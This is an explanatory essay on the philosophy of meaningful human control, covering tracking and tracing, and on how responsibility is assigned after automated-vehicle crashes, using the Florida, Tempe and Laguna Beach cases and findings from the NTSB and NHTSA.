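# Meaningful human control and the analysis of responsibility after automated-vehicle crashes

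## Meaningful human control and responsibility for a crash

Meaningful human control is the standard that people should remain in control of an automated system and morally responsible for what it does, even when nobody is operating it directly. The idea began in arguments about weapons, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to automated vehicles. It has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

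After a crash, investigators can often work out what the car hit, how fast it was moving and what the driver's hands were doing. But these facts are not enough to determine whether anyone controlled the car in a sense that makes blame fair. That depends partly on which kind of automation was in use.

### Who drives and who watches

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard maintained by SAE, a society of vehicle engineers. The table below follows the plainer wording of *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency.

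| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes for a moment in an emergency | Drives and watches the road |
| 1 | Either steers or controls speed | Drives and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Still counts as driving, and watches the road |
| 3 | Does all the driving while engaged | Must be available to take over on request |
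| 4 | Does all the driving within limited areas | Rides |
| 5 | Does all the driving, on all roads and in all conditions | Rides |

At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person behind the wheel must watch the road and remains responsible for the driving. According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), that person is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". At Level 4, or driverless operation, nobody inside has to supervise as long as the car stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed the system for.

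An automation level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in a car park. It describes the role that the design assigns to a person, whatever the person actually does. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. NHTSA adds that every vehicle now on sale in the United States needs its driver's full attention at all times. On this basis, a crash in a privately owned car involves a human driver, however little driving that person was doing. The levels don't indicate whether the person could really have done the part left to them.

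### From weapons to guidance control

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered public debate through campaigners against weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. The group's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked diplomats at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. The phrase spread before that question was settled. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that people had dropped the words about individual attacks, so one speaker might mean control over a weapon and another control over its critical functions. Governments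 have still not agreed on binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes a watered-down agreement that left open whether future measures would be binding.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory of meaningful human control. The two philosophers, both at Delft University of Technology, drew it from the debate on free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions, like other events, have causes. On their view, responsibility depends on the kind of process that produced the action. If it instead required a uniquely human power to escape causes, people might lose responsibility as soon as they handed any decision to a machine.

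In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a compatibilist theory that requires what they called guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that led to it is "moderately reason-responsive" and is the person's own. A mechanism is reason-responsive if, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, a person acting on it would recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and change the action accordingly. Someone with agoraphobia who knows they ought to go out and help a stranger in the street, but cannot, lacks such a mechanism. A person owns a mechanism if they have taken responsibility for it, which means they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to those effects, and have proper evidence for both beliefs. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns that method and cannot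 blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing does not own the motives that someone else implanted, even if those motives respond sensibly to circumstances.

Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with the mechanism by which a single mind produces an action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that mechanism to include machines, so a car's software, its controls, its driver and the people who built it are all part of the process through which someone acts on the road. They call their version of reason-responsiveness "tracking" and their version of ownership "tracing".

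### Tracking

A system under meaningful human control must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, no matter how many devices or layers of software separate a person from the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For a car and a pedestrian, the idea yields a pair of conditionals:

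- if a pedestrian were on the crossing, the car would register a pedestrian;
- if no pedestrian were there, the car would not register one.

Both are claims about what would happen, so a run of correct results does not prove them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case of an image classifier that successfully sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A car that slowed at every crossing because it detected the painted stripes would have the same fault. It would appear to be slowing for pedestrians on ordinary days, but it would not slow for somebody stepping out between parked cars.

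Tracking requires the car to register the facts and act on them as the relevant people have reason to want. If those reasons changed, the car would have to act differently. The theory does not require perfect reliability, since it has to allow for probabilistic systems, but someone then has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

The definition requires a system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. A car could disregard its driver and still meet this tracking condition if it sufficiently tracked the relevant reasons of a designer or a legislator. A system can also meet the condition while serving bad ends. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and it carries out the unlawful attack as intended, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable. Applying the condition also requires first deciding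 which reasons are relevant, and two people who agree on every physical fact about a crash may disagree about that.

### Tracing

Moral philosophers already used the idea of tracing for cases in which a person lacks control at the decisive moment. A drunk driver may be quite incapable at the moment of impact, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, it would not. With automated systems the trail can run through many people, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that it lead to at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who

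- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of its use; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and the role they occupy.

For meaningful human control, the same person must both know the system's limits and feel responsible for accidents. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes how a car can fail this condition. The manufacturer knows the limits of the system and of the people who will supervise it, but shifts responsibility for accidents to drivers through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts the responsibility but badly overestimates the car, so neither party meets both requirements.

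How demanding part (a) is depends on what "in a position to understand" means. On a lenient reading, a driver who could have read the manual satisfies it. Elsewhere Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to require more. They say a military system may fall outside meaningful human control if its commanders, because they lack training and experience, do not see its actions as their own, however strict their legal duty is. Most drivers would pass the lenient test, but we would need evidence about actual drivers to know how many would pass the strict one.

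Tracing is also useful before anything goes wrong, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. A pilot who will have to rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency. The system's designers have a duty to the pilot to make this check possible. A driver who buys a car with partial automation is in a similar position but usually has far less training.

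### Near and distant reasons

John Michon's 1985 model of control, from traffic psychology, separates strategic planning of a trip, tactical manoeuvres and operational control, which is the direct command of steering, braking and acceleration at a given moment. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find the model's standard of control too low for automated cars. Software can have operational control just as a person can, but nobody can hold software responsible. They add that someone who has only chosen a destination might count as being in control, though with "very loose reins".

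They keep the layers and extend them into a scale of human reasons, ordered by how closely each one influences the vehicle's behaviour. Immediate intentions, such as braking or steering left, are the closest. Plans, such as driving home, are further away, followed by norms and values. A distant reason is usually more complex and further from the action in time, and it affects the car through nearer reasons. For example, a driver carries out the plan to go home through a series of turns and changes of speed. Only the relative order of the reasons matters. The scale also helps to identify who holds which reasons. Drivers typically supply the intentions and plans, while governments express their reasons through laws.

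Suppose a driver who is late for work approaches a pedestrian crossing as a woman steps off the kerb. The driver has a foot on the accelerator and intends to keep going. That intention is part of a plan to be at work by nine. The driver also plans to get there without hurting anyone, though this is too obvious to put into words. A more distant reason is the traffic law that obliges drivers to give way, and more distant still is the value that people place on life. The woman has her own reasons, the most immediate being her intention to reach the other side.

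Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose that in such conflicts the car should respond to a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one, and should follow the nearest reason that passes this test. At the crossing, the car brakes because the law takes priority over the driver's pressing the pedal, though on an empty road the car would have responded to the driver.

A car that always responded to the pedal would leave the driver in full operational control but would track the driver's wish to harm nobody rather poorly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control if it makes the vehicle respond better to the reasons that matter. One objection is that software may not soon be able to understand reasons or conflicts between them. They answer that the whole traffic system has to be responsive, including people and roads, and that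 software is only one part of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had similarly argued that a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians may still be under control on a lane where it never meets any.

The scale is more convincing than the rule. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present the rule as one policy among several, and grant that it seems to favour safety over the driver's freedom. In one of their examples, a car disables a tired man's pedals and pulls over so that he has to help at the scene of an accident. The rule also equates distance with importance. Suppose the driver brakes to let somebody cross where no law requires it. Braking conflicts with the more distant plan to be at work by nine, so a car that applied the rule strictly would drive on unless someone had included courtesy among the norms.

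### Kinds of responsibility, and four gaps

"Responsible" has several meanings after a crash. Causal responsibility concerns what brought the crash about, and even an object such as a worn tyre can be causally responsible. Legal responsibility is what a statute or a court assigns, and its conditions vary. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal guilt usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Moral responsibility concerns whether it is fair to blame a person or to demand an explanation from them. A compensation scheme that pays victims without proof of fault may be a good legal way to decide who pays, but it does not settle who is morally responsible.

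A responsibility gap occurs when harm is done and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, arguing that nobody can predict or control them well enough to deserve blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) broaden the concept to four gaps and argue that systems that do not learn can also produce them.

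The culpability gap is the one Matthias had in mind. Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it rests on intention, knowledge or control. A culpability gap occurs when a crash was avoidable but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. For example, the driver might have relied on the carmaker's system, the carmaker on a supplier's software, and the supplier on data from other drivers, so that no individual could have predicted or prevented the crash. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it arose in large bureaucracies long before computers.

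Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people. A gap in moral accountability appears when people can no longer give that explanation, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why an AI system arrived at a diagnosis. Similarly, an engineer could be unable to explain a crash to a bereaved family because the software is opaque or the company keeps its workings secret.

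Public accountability is narrower and applies to public agents, who must explain themselves to a forum that can question them, judge them and perhaps impose consequences. A gap arises when technical experts, often at private companies, make the real decisions and the public cannot easily examine their work. For example, a road agency that approved an automated car without understanding it could explain little to an inquiry.

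Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm. A gap in active responsibility can exist for years without a crash. Some people do not recognize this duty, such as a manager who sincerely believes that the product's effects on others are somebody else's concern. Others recognize it but lack the training to act on it or the ability to resist pressure.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think a culpability gap can be tolerable. They point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this when engineers have kept the risk as low as is technically feasible and no individual bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that a threshold of technical feasibility leaves the decision to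 engineers. These are stronger objections to the threshold than to the comparison with bridges. A crash that is nobody's fault need not be unjust, but somebody should have set the standard of care in advance and be able to defend it.

### Responsible without being able to act

In another version of the crossing case, a Level 2 car is travelling at 50 km/h and the driver is watching the road. The car has braked for pedestrians at the last ten crossings, but this time it fails to detect the woman. The driver sees her and expects the car to slow. She is 20 metres ahead when the driver realises that it will not. If the driver takes a second and a half to react and press the brake, the car covers about 21 metres in that time and reaches her before it begins to slow.

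Under SAE's definitions, this person was the driver, and a court may well find the driver legally responsible because the role includes a duty to supervise. But the driver could not have stopped the car once the failure became apparent. Researchers call this a control gap, in which the vehicle cannot handle an event and the person expected to step in cannot do so. The brakes worked throughout, so an investigator who checked only whether the car responded to its controls would find nothing wrong.

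Moral responsibility, if there is any, has to trace back to an earlier moment. If the driver knew that the system sometimes missed pedestrians, switching it on in town was a little like drinking before driving. If the manufacturer knew and kept quiet, responsibility traces back to the manufacturer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against both scapegoating, in which a driver is blamed without having had a fair capacity to avoid the harm, and impunity, in which no one is blamed for an avoidable crash. Their restatement of tracing requires a person who is able to comply with their role as well as aware of it. The 2018 definition did not spell that out, and the driver at the crossing does not meet the newer version.

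### Judging before, during and after

The evidence for tracking and tracing depends on when evaluators look for it. Design-stage evaluation judges a system from its specification or from imagined scenarios, before anyone has used it on the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want designers to use both tracking and tracing as design criteria. An evaluator can move the pedestrian, remove the painted stripes or dim the light to examine the counterfactuals that tracking involves. But the imagined drivers may be more alert than real ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore call for psychological and social research into whether drivers are able and motivated to do what designers expect of them.

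Runtime evaluation assesses the vehicle's behaviour continuously while it drives. It covers ordinary driving and near misses, which crash investigations do not, and it can compare each decision to brake or continue with the reasons that applied on that stretch of road. It is much weaker on tracing, because the car's behaviour does not show what an engineer understood years earlier.

In post hoc analysis, investigators use records, testimony and reconstruction to judge control or responsibility after a crash. They can show that the car did not respond to a pedestrian on one particular evening, but they have to reconstruct how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances. To assess tracing, they depend heavily on what people wrote down at the time and on what those people later say they knew, and some have good reason to remember selectively. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe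 that a very complex system may become understandable only "after the fact", to a small and select audience, over a long period. An explanation that specialists reach in hindsight, after months of work, does not show that the driver, or anyone in the design office, could have known it in time.

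## Three early crashes tested against tracking and tracing

*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) applied the tracking and tracing conditions to three crashes on American roads. The Delft-based team included traffic engineers, psychologists and two of the philosophers behind the theory, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. In each crash, the vehicle failed to deal with something in front of it, and the driver stepped in too late or apparently not at all. The team concluded that nobody had been in a position to control the vehicle, and that the same was true of partial automation more widely.

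### The evidence for each crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving on a rural highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot controlling its steering and speed. An oncoming truck turned left across the road. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, while an operator sat behind the wheel. On 29 May 2018, another Tesla hit a parked police car in Laguna Beach, California. According to the Associated Press's *U.S. Ends Probe of Fatal Tesla Autopilot Crash Without Recall* (2018), no officer was in the police car and the Tesla driver had minor injuries.

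For Florida, Calvert and colleagues relied mainly on a summary by NHTSA, and for Tempe on a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. For California they had only police statements reported in the press. They recorded the following:

| | Florida, 2016 | Tempe, 2018 | California, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation in use | Tesla Autopilot (Level 2) | Uber's "developmental self-driving system" | Tesla Autopilot (Level 2) |
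| What the automation did | Gave no warning and did not brake; worked as designed | Detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before impact and the need to brake at 1.3 seconds; emergency braking was disabled | Unknown |
| Driver's state | Unknown | Distracted | Unknown |
| Driver's action | None detected | Braked less than a second before impact | Unknown |
| Probable cause | Sensors did not detect the truck | Disabled emergency braking and an inattentive driver | Possibly followed unclear road markings ("not confirmed!") |

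Calvert and colleagues described the official report on the California crash as pending, but no agency appears to have published one. The day after the crash, the NTSB declined to investigate, saying that it did not have to look into every highway crash (The Hill, *NTSB won't investigate Tesla that crashed into parked police car*, 2018).

Three years later, NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) listed the crash among eleven in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. NHTSA had confirmed that either Autopilot or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control was on in each case. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control manages only speed, so the public record does not show whether the Laguna Beach car was steering itself. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) removed the crash from that group because the police car had been parked out of traffic with no lights on, but kept it in a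 broader analysis. The "unknown" entries have therefore never been filled in.

### From operational control to a control gap

Calvert and colleagues first asked who had operational control, meaning who was actually moving the car, regardless of who was assigned the role of driver. They argued that the automation had it in all three cases. The drivers sat behind the wheel but were not steering, accelerating or braking as the danger approached, and even a hand resting on the wheel would have had no significant effect. At Level 2, the automation has operational control almost by definition.

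Calvert and colleagues then tested for tracking, treating the driver and the vehicle as a single system. When a vehicle is about to hit a person or another vehicle, there are moral, social and legal reasons for it to brake or swerve. None of the three vehicles braked suitably, so the researchers concluded that none of the systems tracked the relevant human reasons or was under meaningful human control. They attributed the Florida crash to an impaired sensor. In Tempe, they wrote, the software had detected the pedestrian but dismissed the detection as an anomaly, although in their summary of the evidence they named the disabled emergency braking as a cause. The cause of the California crash was unclear. These differences did not affect their verdict, because in each case the vehicle had not responded to the reasons to brake.

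The first part of tracing requires someone to understand what the system can do. Calvert and colleagues took this to include both knowing the system's limits and being able to use it properly in practice. They did not know how well trained the three drivers were, so they relied on the absence of any suitable evasive action and on research into people who supervise automation. A person whose only task is to watch has too little to do, becomes less aware of the surroundings and reacts more slowly. When a system hands back control in an emergency, drivers often fail to take over correctly in time. Calvert and colleagues found it "highly doubtful" that the three drivers could properly judge either the automation or their own ability to back it up. They thought drivers could be expected to meet the second part of tracing, since anyone told to supervise a car should realise that others may blame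 them if they don't, but a driver has to meet both parts.

The result for the manufacturers was the opposite. They had said publicly that their vehicles could not handle every situation and needed a human monitor, so Calvert and colleagues inferred that the designers understood the system's limits, including its dependence on the driver. But the designers did not seem to recognize their own moral responsibility. Many companies, "although not all", had used disclaimers to protect themselves from legal and moral consequences. After the Laguna Beach crash, for example, Tesla told The Hill that the car continuously reminds drivers of their responsibility to keep their hands on the wheel and maintain control. Calvert and colleagues added that this approach mainly suits American-style law. In many European countries, an authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, and the researchers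 suggested that the authority's officials might also be candidates for tracing.

Their result, for an emergency in a car with a low level of automation, was as follows. The question marks are theirs.

| | Driver | Automation or its designers | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | No, changing to "yes (?)" | Yes (automation) | Automation, changing to "driver (?)" |
| Tracking | No | No (designers) | Nobody |
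| Tracing | No | No (designers) | Nobody |

The first row shows why the control gap is easy to miss. The automation can keep operational control or pass it to the driver at any moment, whether or not the driver is ready, so one of them always has it. The gap appears only when we ask whether the driver can exercise that control, because the vehicle depends on a driver who cannot reliably do what the design requires.

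Calvert and colleagues' case against the manufacturers is weaker than their case against the design. A company that writes a disclaimer presumably expects blame and wants to avoid it. The 2018 definition requires only that a person be in a position to understand that others may blame them, and an engineer at a carmaker surely meets that condition. The designers fail this part only if tracing also requires them to accept responsibility. Tracing also concerns individuals, and a company's disclaimer is poor evidence of what any one engineer believed. Calvert and colleagues do not discuss this difficulty, which comes from comparing their argument with the definition.

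### What investigators found in Florida

When the article appeared, the fullest evidence available on any of the three crashes was the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), which Calvert and colleagues did not use. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign fault, but several of its findings are directly relevant to tracing.

The trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. During that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings. Six of these led to a chime, but none led to the second, louder chime. The driver's last recorded action, nearly two minutes before the impact, was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit.

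The Florida driver had time to react. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds, and the NTSB estimated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. At 74 mph, a car covers about 230 metres in seven seconds, and with a reaction time of a second and a half and hard braking on a dry road, it would need roughly 130 metres to stop. The driver at the pedestrian crossing in the earlier example was watching the road but had too little distance to stop, whereas if the Florida driver lacked a capacity, it was the capacity to keep watching.

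The NTSB accepted that people are poor at monitoring automation, but it could not determine why this driver was inattentive. It found no evidence that he was using his phone or a laptop, although the phone and one laptop were too damaged to examine conclusively. His attention may have lapsed, as the research predicts, or he may have decided to do something else. These possibilities call for different moral judgements, and the control gap argument fits the first much better.

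The NTSB named two probable causes, the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the overreliance by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads (roads that traffic joins and leaves only by ramps). The software still worked on this road, which had junctions and private driveways, and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. The car monitored the driver's engagement by the force on the steering wheel, which the NTSB considered a poor measure because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Board member Christopher Hart added that few owners read the manual, that the road was arguably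 a highway anyway, and that the name "Autopilot" might lead people to think they don't need to pay attention.

These findings support Calvert and colleagues' doubts about the driver and are much better evidence than they had. The NTSB concluded from his pattern of use that he did not understand the system's limitations. Elsewhere it said more cautiously that he "either did not know of or did not heed" the guidance in the manual. If he did not know the limits, he fails the first part of tracing, at least on a strict reading. If he knew them, he had the relevant knowledge, and his responsibility traces back to his decision to ignore it.

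The findings reveal less about the designers. They show that Tesla sold a system that let drivers disengage from driving, and that the company could make disengaging harder, since within months it had shortened some of the delays before a warning and programmed the steering feature to switch off for up to an hour after three warnings. But explaining how a design affected a driver does not show what anyone at the company understood about their own responsibility. Investigators also had to rely on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the car's data, because nobody else had the software to read it.

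Calvert and colleagues do not consider the truck driver, whom the Florida Highway Patrol cited for failing to yield. This is reasonable if the question is whether the car was under meaningful human control, since he was not part of the system they were analysing. But it means their analysis cannot be a full account of who was responsible for the crash.

### Whether one failure disproves tracking

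Calvert and colleagues concluded directly from the failure to brake that the vehicles did not track human reasons. That inference is hard to reconcile with guidance control, the idea from which tracking comes. For Fischer and Ravizza, reason-responsiveness is a disposition of the mechanism behind an action, and philosophers identify it by imagining how the mechanism would respond in other circumstances. Just as a smoke alarm that misses one fire may still be disposed to respond to smoke, a car that fails to brake once may still be disposed to brake for obstacles.

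A theory of responsibility has to allow for such failures. A driver who sees a pedestrian on a crossing, knows the law and accelerates anyway has ignored a strong reason to stop. If that one failure proved a lack of guidance control, it would excuse the driver and everyone else who knowingly does wrong. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require much less than a perfect record. On their view, as Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises it in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, the mechanism must lead the agent to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on some reasons in some circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise require an automated system to track reasons on "a sufficient number of occasions". Calvert and colleagues never say how many would be sufficient. This objection is an inference from the theory's own definitions and is not taken from a published reply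 to their article.

They nearly raise this point in their discussion, where they write that an accident "does not have to indicate a loss of control", although it can often be traced to a control gap where one exists. They add that even human drivers who were in control might not have prevented these crashes. Both remarks are sensible, but they undercut the earlier argument that a failure to brake was enough to put all three vehicles outside meaningful human control.

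A single failure can still be good evidence if we know why it happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a British naval defence system in the Falklands War that, in their account, classified an incoming Argentine Exocet missile as friendly. They take this error to show that the system could not track whether a missile was hostile. The inference is reasonable because they also explain the error. The system responded to the type of missile, which Britain's allies used, and would presumably have made the same mistake with the next Argentine Exocet.

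The same analysis applies to the Florida crash. Calvert and colleagues describe a sensor as impaired, which suggests a fault that another Tesla might not have had. But the NTSB found that the car's automation "was not designed to" identify a truck crossing its path. NHTSA tested a Model S and a comparable Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles, although the Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions. None of the companies NHTSA contacted said that its emergency braking systems through the 2016 model year were designed for crossing traffic.

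In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot was on, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Together, the design, the tests and this second crash are good evidence that the automation was not disposed to respond to crossing trucks. The design left responding to them to the driver, so judging the whole system also requires knowing how drivers usually behaved, and the Florida data cover only one driver's trip in detail.

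In Tempe, the disabled emergency braking would also have been unavailable for the next pedestrian, so that failure also reflects a standing feature of the system. The NTSB's final report criticised Uber's safety management as well as the operator. The verdict on the California crash has no comparable support, because nobody has published an explanation of why the car hit the police vehicle, and we cannot tell whether the cause was a rare error or a permanent limitation.

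Calvert and colleagues could reply that the 2018 definition requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons. They would then need to show only that nobody had demonstrated tracking in these cars, not that the cars failed to track. That makes the three verdicts easier to defend, but it also means the crashes matter little to them, since a car that had never hit anything would also fail if nobody had demonstrated its responsiveness.

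### Whose reasons the cars failed to track

The tracking verdict also depends on what counts as a reason. Calvert and colleagues define reasons as any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour, such as intentions and plans. In their example, a driver wants to get home quickly and so intends to ignore a stop sign, and they say we would hope that an automated system would stop anyway. But when they assess the crashes, they ask what a vehicle ought to do from a moral, social and legal perspective, which is a different test from whether it did what somebody intended.

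Veluwenkamp's objection concerns this ambiguity. He distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires on which someone acts, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because guidance control does. People under hypnosis or with an addiction still act on beliefs and desires, but they lack control because they cannot respond to good reasons to act differently. He criticises an earlier paper on truck platooning for defining reasons as motivating factors. The 2020 article, which shares four authors with that paper, uses almost the same definition.

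The distinction matters in the Florida case, although Veluwenkamp does not discuss it. The driver set the speed to 74 mph, and the car maintained it. If he never noticed the truck, he did not intend to brake for it, so the car followed his most immediate intention and frustrated only his more distant plan to arrive safely. But the truck's presence was a normative reason to brake whether or not he had seen it, and the car did not respond to that reason. Veluwenkamp's reading therefore supports the verdict that tracking failed. It may also explain why Calvert and colleagues enter "no" for the driver under tracking but say in the text that the systems "might in some sense" have tracked the driver.

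His second argument is less helpful to them. Some normative reasons are agent-relative, meaning they apply only to particular people. If I should visit a woman because she is my mother, that is not a reason for a stranger to visit her. Other reasons are agent-neutral and apply to everyone. Classical utilitarianism treats all moral reasons this way, since it holds that everyone has the same reason to bring about as much happiness as possible. If the reason to avoid hitting the truck is agent-neutral, it applies equally to the driver, the designer and the regulator. We can say the car failed to respond to it, but we cannot use that failure to decide which of them was responsible.

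Veluwenkamp offers defenders of the theory three options. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but that would rule out many versions of consequentialism. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility that tracking was based on. He prefers the third option, which is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use tracing instead.

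The first option may have fewer drawbacks in traffic cases than he suggests. Traffic law gives people different duties according to their roles. The truck driver had a duty to yield and the Tesla driver had a duty to supervise his car, but a designer in California or an official in Washington had neither duty. A utilitarian could reply that these duties are only rules for promoting everyone's safety, in which case the reasons behind them are still shared.

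If Veluwenkamp is right, Calvert and colleagues had no basis for asking separately whether the cars tracked the drivers' reasons and the designers' reasons, because when the same fact gives both groups the same reason, a car tracks both or neither. Responsibility would then depend entirely on tracing. For tracing, they had general research on drivers, disclaimers from manufacturers, and almost nothing about what any particular person had known.

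### Three crashes and the drives that went well

Calvert and colleagues used the three crashes as a "proxy" for vehicles then on the road. They extended their conclusion to Levels 1 to 3, reasoning that people and automation share the driving at all of these levels. But they chose only crashes, so their findings leave out most cases in which a car misses a hazard and the driver notices in time. Those cases usually end without a crash to investigate.

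Suppose partially automated cars miss 1,000 serious hazards in a year. There will be ten crashes if drivers deal with 990 of the hazards, and 900 if they deal with only 100. Either way, a researcher who selects three crashes will find three drivers who failed to prevent one, even though drivers are excellent supervisors in the first scenario and hopeless in the second. This objection is an inference from how Calvert and colleagues chose their cases, not a published critique of their article.

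In their introduction, they estimate that people had driven many hundreds of millions of miles in vehicles capable of Level 2 automation or higher. They also cite a rate of one accident per 42,017 miles for automated vehicles, with most of the accidents at very low speeds, and acknowledge that the evidence on whether such vehicles are safer than ordinary ones is inconclusive. But they do not use these figures when they generalise from the crashes.

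The conclusion rests partly on research on monitoring, which gives a reason independent of the three crashes to expect that drivers will sometimes stop paying attention. One well-documented crash may be enough to show that a control gap can occur, but the three crashes cannot show how often it occurs. They are also weak evidence about Levels 1 and 3, which give the driver a different task. The research on sudden handovers is relevant to Level 3, but none of the three crashes involved a takeover request from a Level 3 system.

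Larger reviews have since found a similar pattern. In 2022, NHTSA examined sixteen crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds. Detailed data existed for eleven of the crashes. None of those eleven drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all had their hands on the wheel. Nine had received no warning to pay attention until the last minute before impact. Most of these drivers seem to have been doing what the car's monitoring system required and still did not respond. These crashes are better evidence of a design flaw than the Florida trip, on which the driver hardly touched the wheel.

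NHTSA also reviewed 191 Tesla crashes of various kinds. It set aside 85 because of outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or because it lacked the information for a definite assessment. About half of the remaining 106 showed signs that the driver had not responded adequately. In about a quarter, the main factor appeared to be that the driver used the system in conditions where the manual warned it might not work properly. When NHTSA closed the investigation in 2024, it concluded that "in certain circumstances" Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. This resembles the control gap that Calvert and colleagues described, but the finding concerns one manufacturer's system. NHTSA also chose the 191 crashes partly because they had enough data to study, so they were not a random sample.

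In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, and the NTSB again found overreliance and a design that let the driver disengage from driving. According to the BBC's *Tesla Autopilot design 'led to' crash*, Tesla responded that owners had driven billions of miles with Autopilot on. But a mile on which nothing crosses the car's path does not test whether the car or its driver would respond to a crossing truck. The total also would not show whether a driver had prevented a crash by braking in time.

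After the Florida crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and the miles driven with automation on. Researchers could use these reports to calculate crash rates and compare manufacturers. They would also need records of near misses and interventions to find out how often drivers make up for what the automation misses. Later critics complained that crash analysis leaves out this real-time interaction between driver and car.

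## The Tempe crash, its investigation and its prosecution

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, left a fuller record than the other early crashes because the car was a test vehicle that stored its sensor data and filmed its driver. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself north along Mill Avenue, where the speed limit is 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, a 44-year-old Uber employee, sat behind the wheel. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

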